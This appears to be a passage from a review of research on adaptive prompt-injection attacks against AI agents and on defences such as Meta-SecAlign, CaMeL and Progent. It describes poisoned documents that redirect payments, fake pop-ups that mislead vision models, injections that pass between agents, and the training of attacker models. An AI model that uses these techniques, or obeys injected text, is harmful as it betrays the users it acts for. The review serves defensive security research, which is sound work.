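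Most submissions failed. In the scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded on the undefended agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place. By that measure MELON looks very effective. But if each of $n$ independent submissions has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.004$ and $n = 500$, this is about 87%. Participants learned from their attempts, so the submissions weren't independent, but the formula shows how a crowd can break a defence that stops nearly every attempt.

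The success rates per submission also don't reliably show how much a defence helps. In one Slack scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without a defence and 43.7% worked with Spotlighting. The rate may have been higher with Spotlighting because participants with different skills tried the two versions, or because people resubmitted texts that already worked in order to shorten them, rather than because Spotlighting's markers made the agent more vulnerable.

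Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated attacks can't yet replace people. They advise companies to give human testers full details of the defence, which their own participants didn't have. They also advise academic researchers, who can rarely afford a competition, to try to break their own defence by hand and then make it easy for others to attack it.

### Can anyone else repeat the attacks?

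Ma and colleagues object that Nasr and colleagues often had a human in the loop, which makes the attacks "neither reproducible nor scalable". A benchmark has to give comparable results whenever someone tests a new defence. People competing for prizes can't provide that, because they might do better next year after learning more, or worse if the prizes are smaller.

The objection applies more to the competition than to the rest of the study. Ma and colleagues also write that human experts gave the search attack feedback, but according to the study's appendix, the search worked without human guidance. The search and the competition also have separate results. For example, the 96% against Meta-SecAlign came from the search alone.

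A larger obstacle was that Nasr and colleagues didn't release their code, and outsiders couldn't obtain the model behind the reinforcement-learning attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper that shares three authors with the 2025 study, reports that researchers can rerun almost no published adaptive attacks on a new model, because most authors withhold code or attacking models for fear of misuse. It found only one reproducible open-source attacker, Siren. Against an agent with Gemini 3.6 Flash and its provider's extra defences, Siren succeeded in 2 of the same 80 AgentDojo cases.

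That low figure probably reflects Siren's weakness more than the agent's robustness. DeepMind's own attack succeeded in 6 of the 80 cases with only 25 queries each. In a separate test with harmless goals and no extra defences, the strongest version of that attack succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with up to 320 attempts each, and in 34 of 100 on the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Developers who can only get a weak attack will still overestimate their agents' robustness, as they would with fixed tests.

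One verified break is still enough to refute a claim of robustness, even if the attacker can't explain how to repeat it. AgentDojo's automatic checks make a break easy to verify. Ma and colleagues argue similarly that a single success on their own benchmark already shows what a realistic attacker can achieve.

This reply works against a claim that a defence stops all attacks, but many developers claim only a low success rate, and one break doesn't contradict an ASR of 2%. An ASR of 96% does contradict the idea that 2% describes the risk from a determined attacker. But the 96% figure depends on the budget, the attacking model and the choice of cases, so other researchers need to be able to measure it again, particularly to find out whether a new defence is better than an old one. The lack of code therefore did little to weaken the study's main conclusion, but it made the study hard to build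 on.

### How the defences' developers responded

Some developers of the broken defences have since run adaptive attacks of their own. Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, for example, helped to create PIGuard and later co-wrote AutoDojo. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against PIGuard 28% of the time, well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues found on other models, but its attacker had a far smaller budget, so the results don't conflict.

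Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who worked on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, have accepted the results in two papers with colleagues. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) write in *SecOPD* that results from fixed attacks overstate Meta-SecAlign's robustness. They applied Meta-SecAlign's training method to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested it with PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model for each target. On a benchmark of ordinary instructions without tools, PISmith succeeded in 94.0% of cases, only slightly less than the 97.9% on the model without this training. Their new training method, SecOPD, reduced the rate to 9.0%.

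Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the unreleased search attack in *SecPO*. The paper reports that the original attack's author confirmed the reproduction. That author, Chawin Sitawarin, is also a co-author of *SecPO*. The released version uses cheaper models, so running it on all 80 AgentDojo cases costs less than $200, even if every attack uses its full budget. This greatly weakens the reproducibility objection, at least for the search attack.

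For their main comparison, they kept the original, more expensive attacking model and the limit of 800 attempts. On Qwen3.6-27B, the attack succeeded in 65 of the 80 cases without special training, 63 with Meta-SecAlign's method and 7 with SecPO, a new method that includes training on attacks optimised by search. Meta-SecAlign's training gave almost no protection against this attack. SecPO did much better on the kind of test that its predecessor had failed.

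The agents in these tests also repeated the user's request after each tool result, so the seven successes reflect the combined effect of SecPO and Prompt Sandwiching. The developers ran the test themselves, and they don't treat the problem as solved. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as necessary to the user's task, much like those that got past the prompt defences and filters in 2025.

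Chen and colleagues also ran the search attack against SecOPD on the benchmark without tools. The attack succeeded in 86.7% of cases, compared with 9.0% for PISmith. The search had 800 attempts per case and PISmith had ten, which may explain much of the difference.

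## Is full knowledge a fair assumption about attackers of a closed system?

A developer could fairly object that a white-box test of a closed model measures the danger from an attacker who doesn't exist. The attackers who broke the twelve defences had up to 800 tries per case, and some could see a filter's confidence scores. Someone who plants a false bill for a stranger's assistant may get only one try, and a failure might alert the user. If the assistant runs on a closed model, the attacker can't read the weights or compute a gradient. They also don't see the developer's prompt or know how the user will phrase the request.

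### The case against white-box tests

Security researchers were questioning the assumption of full knowledge before agents were common. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) cited evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and asked researchers to base threat models on what an attack costs. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with what 271 practitioners said about their use of AI. They found that every threat model fitted some real use, but that research often gave attackers access they rarely have in practice.

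Researchers who attack agents concede that real attackers often know less than their tests assume. *May I have your Attention?* calls its assumption that the attacker knows the entire prompt "often unrealistic". The black-box attacker in *AutoPI* cannot access the model's weights, but it knows the user's task and gets many attempts. The paper notes that a real attacker rarely knows the target deployment and risks being caught with every failed attempt.

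The lack of known gradient attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers have no reason to compute gradients while simpler methods work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detection systems, where nobody has concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to avoid detection. The objection also applies to only part of the research on agents, since most of the attacks on the twelve defences used no gradients.

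### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

The usual argument for assuming full knowledge comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues cite this principle when they assume an attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. They want to find out whether a defence works at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break.

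Kerckhoffs's principle lets the defender keep a key secret. A key is short, and its owner can replace it after a leak. The design of a filter is harder to protect, because employees know it and the developer may have published it. A company can guard a model's weights like a key, but replacing them after a leak means training the model again. So the principle gives a good reason to assume that the attacker knows the defence, but a much weaker one to assume that they have the weights.

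Several researchers assume that the attacker knows how the system is designed, but not necessarily that the attacker has access to the model's weights. Athalye and colleagues thought that any convincing threat model should at least grant the attacker the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it, but not necessarily its weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* assumes that the attacker knows the prompt templates and tool formats, and treats access to the weights as a separate question. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as standard an attacker who knows the deployed defence but controls neither the weights nor the program that enforces the defence.

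Attackers can also get the weights of some agents, because anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma. However, an agent's developer may have fine-tuned its copy privately. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes white-box attacks as relevant to open models, insiders and leaked weights, and black-box attacks as the most realistic for commercial applications.

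### How much an outsider can find out

Parts of a closed design are often public. *ChatInject* (2025), for example, tested other models with the system prompt Anthropic released for Claude. A company that builds an agent on Claude can still keep its own prompt secret.

An attacker may also succeed without knowing the design. The search attack did better against MELON with the defence's paper and code, but it usually succeeded without them.

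How many tries an attacker gets depends on how people access the agent. If a company sells its assistant to the public, an attacker can open an account and practise on it without alerting any victim. Ma and colleagues argue that their black-box attacker is realistic because it only needs to rent time on a frontier model and post content that the agent might read. An attacker can't practise like this on an agent that a company uses only internally, so the objection that attackers get few tries is much stronger for those agents.

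### An attacker who knows the defence but has no weights

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested an attacker between the two extremes. The attacker targets agents that browse websites for their users by putting a pop-up on a page, for instance with a message that the session has expired and the visitor must sign in again. The text looks harmless, and the screenshot doesn't show the button's malicious destination.

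The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three attack goals: making the agent download a file, type into a false sign-in form or grant a permission. This gave 180 pages for each of two agents. One agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. An attack succeeded if the agent took the final step before the defence raised an alarm or blocked an action.

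The fixed attack used the same pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model received a plain description of the defence, including its inputs and decision rules, but no source code, weights or gradients. The model could rewrite the pop-up's text and change some background settings, with up to ten trials per page. After each trial it received feedback, such as the detector's report. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times. The table shows the share of these runs in which the attack succeeded. The figure before each arrow is the result for the fixed pages.

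| Defence | Agent with page elements | Agent with screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed pages only) | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, which checks the screenshot's appearance and wording | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense, which adds examples of caution to the prompt | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
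| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| LLaVA prompt, which asks a model to detect injections | 89.3% → 95.9% | 92.0% → 95.9% |

Across all the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on each agent. That average is weak evidence of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker, because the fixed pages already succeeded at least 87% of the time in 16 of the 21 combinations of agent and defence. Against the LLaVA prompt, which raised no alarms on the fixed pages, the adaptive attacks increased the success rate by four to seven points. This suggests how much the search improves a pop-up when there is no detector to evade. The increases against SnapGuard were 54 and 65 points, and most of that gain must come from evading the defence.

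Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew the design but received no feedback, so the results can't show whether knowing the design or receiving feedback mattered more. SnapGuard's feedback included its measurements of the page. An outsider could read a published description of SnapGuard but might never see those measurements.

The results for WARD-2B show that an attacker sometimes needs little knowledge of a defence to beat it. WARD-2B blocked every successful attack from an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious request. It did almost nothing against the new fixed pop-ups, although their wording was the same for every defence. When the researchers retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, the attack success rate fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% on one agent and 77% on the other. The comparison used the fixed pages, so it doesn't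 show how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

### Can an attacker practise on another model?

An attacker without a closed model's weights could develop an attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such attacks transfer mainly from robust models to weaker ones.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to attack 13 models, then retested 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the more vulnerable Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could adapt an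 attack that worked on one model for the next, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

Other studies also found that attacks transfer better from stronger models to weaker ones than the other way round. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for jailbreaks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, reports that models from the same provider tend to share weaknesses.

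An attacker may gain little from using gradients from a small open model against a strong closed one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B against other models. Texts optimised for one task succeeded in 61% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, 25% on the larger Qwen3-32B, and fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Texts optimised to work across many tasks did no better on those last three, though they reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

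An attacker's skill at writing injections may transfer to new models better than any particular injection does. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacking model in stages, the last against GPT-5.6-Terra, with only black-box access to its targets. It then wrote new injections for six models it had never trained on. With ten attempts per case, at least one worked in 22% of cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47% on GPT-6 Luna and 95% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Before training, the attacking model had succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases on any of the six. It had the user's request and the content surrounding the injection, which is more information than many outsiders would have, but it didn't need any target's weights.

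Zhang and colleagues also tested their successful pages on agents running two other models, with the same defences in place. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in all 42 combinations, but they usually succeeded about as often when the new agents had no defence. The result mainly shows that a page fitted to a defence can still evade it when the agent's model changes. A developer who reuses a public defence therefore can't rely on keeping the choice of model secret.

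### A white-box setting that nobody ran

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat black-box attack as the intended case and white-box attack as an upper bound. Their benchmark simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant run by a team of five language-model agents. An attacker has up to ten turns to send messages while posing as, for instance, a manager or a supplier. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions.

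After each turn, the black-box attacker receives a short summary that includes whether a safeguard blocked the message and how many alarms are active. The white-box attacker also sees every change in the plant's state, the safeguards' reasons and all messages between the agents. Neither attacker has the models' weights, so "white-box" here means being able to observe the system's operation, not the models' internals.

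Lee and colleagues report no results for the white-box setting, so nobody knows how much the extra information would help. Black-box attacks generated separately for each model succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also replayed 149 recorded sessions unchanged against four models, and success rates ranged from 8.7%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, to 12.1%. The replayed sessions covered a different mix of conditions, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the reversed order is another reason not to rank models by fixed attacks.

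The replays are also evidence against transfer. Fifty sessions beat at least one model, but none beat all four. Of the 17 that beat GPT-5.4-mini, only four beat any other model. Lee and colleagues describe the models' weaknesses as almost disjoint, which is a slight overstatement. If the models had failed independently at the measured rates, about 55 sessions would have beaten at least one model, and probably none would have beaten all four. The data therefore suggest that success against one model does little to predict success against the others, not that each model resists the attacks that beat the rest.

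### Which test answers which question

A white-box test estimates how badly the defence could fail if attackers knew everything about it. A poor search can make this estimate far too low, as happened with GCG on undefended agents.

A black-box test measures how exposed the agent is to a particular outsider, whose knowledge, feedback and number of tries the tester has to specify. The result doesn't cover a more capable outsider. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack. That extra knowledge helped the participants, but a more skilled attacker could still exceed the rates. *AutoPI* says more cautiously that its results neither estimate real-world risk nor set an upper bound on what other attackers might achieve.

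The most relevant attacker of a publicly available agent on a closed model knows the defence and can practise against the agent many times, but doesn't have the model's weights. A white-box test adds information about what would happen if the weights leaked. If the agent runs on an unmodified open-weight model, anyone can already get the weights, so the objection that white-box testing is unrealistic is much weaker.

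## Do defences that limit an agent's actions hold up better?

An attacker can keep rewording text until a filter fails to recognise the attack or a trained model fails to resist it. A defence that limits actions only has to stop untrusted content from causing a forbidden action. Ordinary software can check for that without recognising the attack, however persuasive the text is.

In most published tests, defences that limit an agent's actions have held up better against adaptive attacks than filters and prompt wording have. But these tests have been weaker than the ones that broke the twelve defences, and the rules protect only against what they forbid. Stricter rules also tend to block more of the user's legitimate work.

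### CaMeL plans before it reads

Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work between two language models. For the bill, it would run like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and amount, and sends one payment.
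2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the bill's text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model reads the bill and returns the account number and amount. It has no tools, so planted text can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before making the payment, it checks this record against a security policy, such as a rule that account numbers must come from the user.

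The first three steps give what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, which means untrusted text can't add actions to the plan. If the bill contains an instruction to change the user's password, the agent won't carry it out, because the program has no such step.

A false account number is harder to stop, because the program was already set to pay whatever account the bill listed. Only the policy in step 4 can prevent the theft, but it would also block the real payment, so CaMeL asks the user to confirm. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that the attacker can then try to deceive the user, and that people tire of approving requests.

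### Progent checks each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, keep the ordinary agent loop but put a check between the agent and its tools. A policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use. For the bill, the process could be:

1. A language model writes a policy from the user's request. It might let the agent read this one file and send money to any account.
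2. After the agent reads the bill, the model proposes an update, such as limiting payments to the account named in the bill.
3. A solver, which is a program that works through logical conditions, determines whether the update would add permissions or only remove them. Removals take effect automatically, while additions need approval from a person or a preset rule.
4. When the agent tries to make the payment, Progent blocks it unless a rule in the current policy allows it.

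If planted text leads the model to propose a new permission to send email, the solver will flag it. Shi and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval and Progent cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 39.9% to 1.0%.

However, if the poisoned bill names the attacker's account, the update in step 2 allows payments only to that account. The update takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions. If the first policy had allowed no payments at all, the user would be asked to approve one, and would have to notice the wrong account number to stop the attack.

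### AutoDojo's results

Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo, their black-box search, against both defences on five models. The table gives the higher of two ASRs, one for the fixed text and one for AutoDojo's, and then the share of 57 ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it wasn't under attack.

| Model | ASR: no defence | ASR: CaMeL | ASR: Progent | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: CaMeL | Tasks: Progent |
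|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 66.7% | 26.3% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 63.2% | 28.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 89.5% | 38.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% | 63.2% |

Adapting the text helped the attacker very little against defences that limit an agent's actions. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against Progent by about two points at most, compared with 28 points against the filter PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. The few attacks that beat CaMeL were all in the travel setting.

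CaMeL cut the share of tasks the agent completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, while with Progent the agent completed only two to six fewer of the 57 tasks. In the bank setting, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 15 of 16 tasks with no defence and 6 with CaMeL.

The search was also weaker than it could have been, because Ma and colleagues saved money by using a cheaper model to write Progent's policies during the search than in the final test. They therefore describe the resulting attack success rates as lower bounds. More importantly, the benchmark fixes the attacker's goals. Rewording a request can't get past a rule that forbids the action, but a real attacker could choose a different harm that the rules allow.

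Defences that also rely on a model's judgement were easier to beat. DRIFT checks the agent's actions against a plan, but it also has a language model look for instructions that conflict with the user's task. AutoDojo more than doubled the ASR against DRIFT, to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

By contrast, in the *APEX* researchers' tests on the benchmark ASB, AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against CaMeL. CaMeL's guarantee depends on which inputs an implementation treats as trusted, so the increase may partly reflect how the researchers adapted it to ASB. Even so, near-zero rates on AgentDojo may not carry over to other settings.

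### An independent test of Progent

The June 2026 study *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* attacked the part of Progent that an attacker can influence, the model that writes the policy. The researchers work at LaunchSafe Research, which didn't develop Progent but builds security tools on the same principle. They ran both the agent and the policy writer on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their injection described the harmful action as an authorised, necessary step to try to get the policy writer to add it to the policy. Progent's settings allowed such additions.

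The researchers combined the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker goal for that setting. The table shows the average ASR over three runs.

| Setting | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

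Progent clearly stopped most of the fixed attacks. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence for the defence, because the adaptive attack did worse overall than the fixed text it was meant to improve on. The researchers suspect that the adaptive attack's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try this attack on the undefended agent, so we don't know whether it would have worked there. They used only one handwritten template and no gradients, and they warn that a stronger attack could still succeed.

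We can't learn anything about Progent from the office setting, because no attack worked there even without a defence. If that setting were excluded, the three averages would be 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. The three runs repeated the same cases, so their close agreement isn't evidence that other tasks would give similar results.

Progent had bigger drawbacks here than in AutoDojo's tests. The share of user tasks completed under the fixed attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. This may be because Qwen2.5-7B is bad at writing policies. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o for this.

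This is no longer the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, and may never have been, although Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) call it that in *guardscope*. Ma and colleagues also tested Progent adaptively, and the LaunchSafe study describes itself as a reproduction of attacks by Progent's developers, who reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% on GPT-4o. None of these tests used gradients from the agent's model, so they don't show how well Progent would withstand a strong white-box attack.

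### Harmful values in permitted actions

Limiting an agent's actions doesn't stop an attacker who can do the damage through a permitted one. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases around this idea. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the correct amount as $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule about which tools it may use doesn't stop it from refunding the wrong amount.

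Across five models, these attacks succeeded an average of 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with a defence that applied a policy to tool calls. The attackers had chosen harms that the defence's rules didn't cover, but hadn't adapted their texts to it.

A policy can cover amounts and recipients if someone specifies which source may set each value. To test CaMeL, the researchers wrote such rules for their own tools and decided which fields of each tool result to trust. Rules like these don't suit free text, which policies generally don't restrict. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as an email body or a note explaining a decision.

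It's hard to write a good policy for a vague request because it's unclear which actions to allow. Ma and colleagues found that for these requests Progent and DRIFT often allowed only tools that read information, which stops both the attack and the task. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash with Progent, AutoDojo still succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases (21%) with the vaguest requests, compared with about 4% of the others.

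**Software errors and gaps in coverage** can also undermine a sound rule. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a known flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it. And a rule applies only to actions that pass through the check. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. For example, an agent may start a background process that keeps acting after the tool call has passed the check. By their analysis, five of them bypass every type of check they considered except monitoring in the operating system's kernel.

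### Agents that read screens

An agent that operates a computer through screenshots normally looks at the screen before each click, but CaMeL's planner must not see untrusted content. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore had the planner write a program with branches for the screens that might appear. A separate vision model finds buttons and checks conditions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

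Planted text still can't add an action, but an attacker can deceive the vision model and so influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Plans often include a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and ended up on the attacker's site.

They then tried to block the attack by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code. This worked for a simple advertisement but failed for one built in HTML5. Asking other models to confirm the click didn't solve the problem, because those models struggled to tell fake cookie notices from real ones without also rejecting harmless actions.

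A second attack used gradients to change the pixels of an advertisement, so that the vision model directed the agent to click on it. This attack got past even the strictest version of the check by other models. White-box access helps the attacker control what the vision model reports, but it doesn't expose the planner to the screen. Both attacks were demonstrations, so they don't show how often branch steering would succeed across many tasks.

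CaMeL's data-flow policies are difficult to use in this setting, and Foerster and colleagues left them out. A rule can restrict a tool that sends money, but it is harder to write a rule for a click, which can do almost anything depending on what is under the cursor.

The paper reports that the protected agent keeps up to 57% of its performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks without the defence. With CaMeL, it completed 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on its first attempt. Users can't usually run a task five times and keep the best result, so the 28% figure is closer to what they would experience.

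### Messages between agents

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A coordinator gave instructions to one agent that read the database and another that sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

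That instruction never reached the coordinator's planner. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary, which still contained the planted text, into its message to the second agent. The second agent handled the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner treated the planted text as trusted and added the email to its program. Both agents followed CaMeL's rules, but the data became an instruction when it passed between them.

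The researchers fixed this by splitting each message into instructions, which can't depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving planner can't read. They tested this version, multi-CaMeL, by dividing AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and running 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

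The 0.2% probably understates the danger of using ordinary CaMeL in a team of agents. The benchmark's fixed attacks were not written to exploit messages between agents, yet every attack that still succeeded did so through those messages. An attacker who knew about this weakness could target it. Multi-CaMeL should be harder to beat because its design closes that route, but its 0.0% also comes from fixed attacks.

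On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, ordinary CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points. CaMeL may therefore reduce task completion less when the planning model is better, though most of the remaining failures occurred because the need for a different action became clear only partway through a task.

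### The cost on open-ended tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, compared with all 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark. An agent might, for example, try to log in to a website and find that it first has to fetch a code from the user's email. The new benchmark's tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores everything it reads will fail.

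The table shows three models' completion rates on ordinary tasks without an attack, and the ASR of the benchmark's fixed attack against each model.

| Model | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: CaMeL | Tasks: Progent | ASR: no defence | ASR: CaMeL | ASR: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
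| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score is meaningless here because the agent completed no tasks. The agent had to follow a program that was fixed before it read anything, so it couldn't respond to what it found. Progent can update its policy, but Li and colleagues found that it often assigned the wrong permissions when there were many tools. Over long tasks, these errors built up until Progent had blocked almost every useful action.

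The test was somewhat harsh on both defences. Li and colleagues told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have failed. But these designs are meant to ask the user to approve actions that their rules don't allow. With a person available, the agents might have completed more tasks, though with more interruptions.

Ma and colleagues' results on AgentDyn are worse for Progent. With Progent, the agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed only 7% of users' tasks when nobody was attacking it, while the fixed attack succeeded in 15% of cases. The attack's higher success rate is probably due in part to the attackers' tasks being simpler.

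Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, seems to offer a much better balance on AgentDyn, where it completed 55% of ordinary tasks with an ASR of 9%. But this result also comes from a fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against the same model in 96% of their AgentDojo cases. A developer who chose Meta-SecAlign over Progent based on AgentDyn would get a far more useful agent, but could greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who adapts.

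CaMeL also takes work to set up. Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each setting. *INFUSE* (2026), which tests agents that run shell commands, used a simplified version of CaMeL because a full port was beyond its scope. Its conclusions about CaMeL apply only to that version.

A newer defence, ROPE, suggests that limiting actions doesn't have to reduce task completion this much. It blocks a tool call if a sensitive value, such as a recipient, came from untrusted content rather than the user. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43% of ordinary tasks with ROPE and 47% without it. Neither the fixed attack nor AutoDojo succeeded against ROPE in more than 3% of cases. In AgentDojo's banking environment, no attack succeeded against ROPE or CaMeL, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 13 of 16 tasks with ROPE and only 6 with CaMeL.

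ROPE's results varied, though. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed from 37% to 25%. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, 15% of fixed attacks still succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. Four of AutoDojo's authors also developed ROPE, so independent researchers still need to try to break it.

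## Can trained attackers replace human testers, and does training against them help?

The 2025 contest showed that a crowd of people can break agents that one automated search fails to break, but a company can't hold a contest every time it changes a model. Several groups have therefore trained language models to write injections. The best of these attackers found more working injections than people did in the same scenarios, and agents trained on such attacks became much harder for the same attacker to hijack. There is less evidence that this training protects agents against other attackers.

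### How a model learns to write injections

Reinforcement learning, which Nasr and colleagues also used, changes the attacking model's weights, so the model can use what it has learned on new cases. For the poisoned bill, the training could run like this:

1. The attacking model receives a goal, such as moving money to a certain account, and writes a group of 16 injections.
2. The testers plant each injection in the bill and run the defended agent.
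3. An injection earns a reward of 1 if the money moves and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm changes the attacking model's weights to make the successful injections more probable and the failed ones less probable.
5. The process repeats with other goals and documents.

This requires no access to the agent's weights, because the reward depends only on what the agent does. A common algorithm for step 4, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each injection with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of injection $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the injection's advantage is

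$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

If one injection in 16 works, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Against a strong defence, this can happen in almost every group.

### PISmith and the problem of rare rewards

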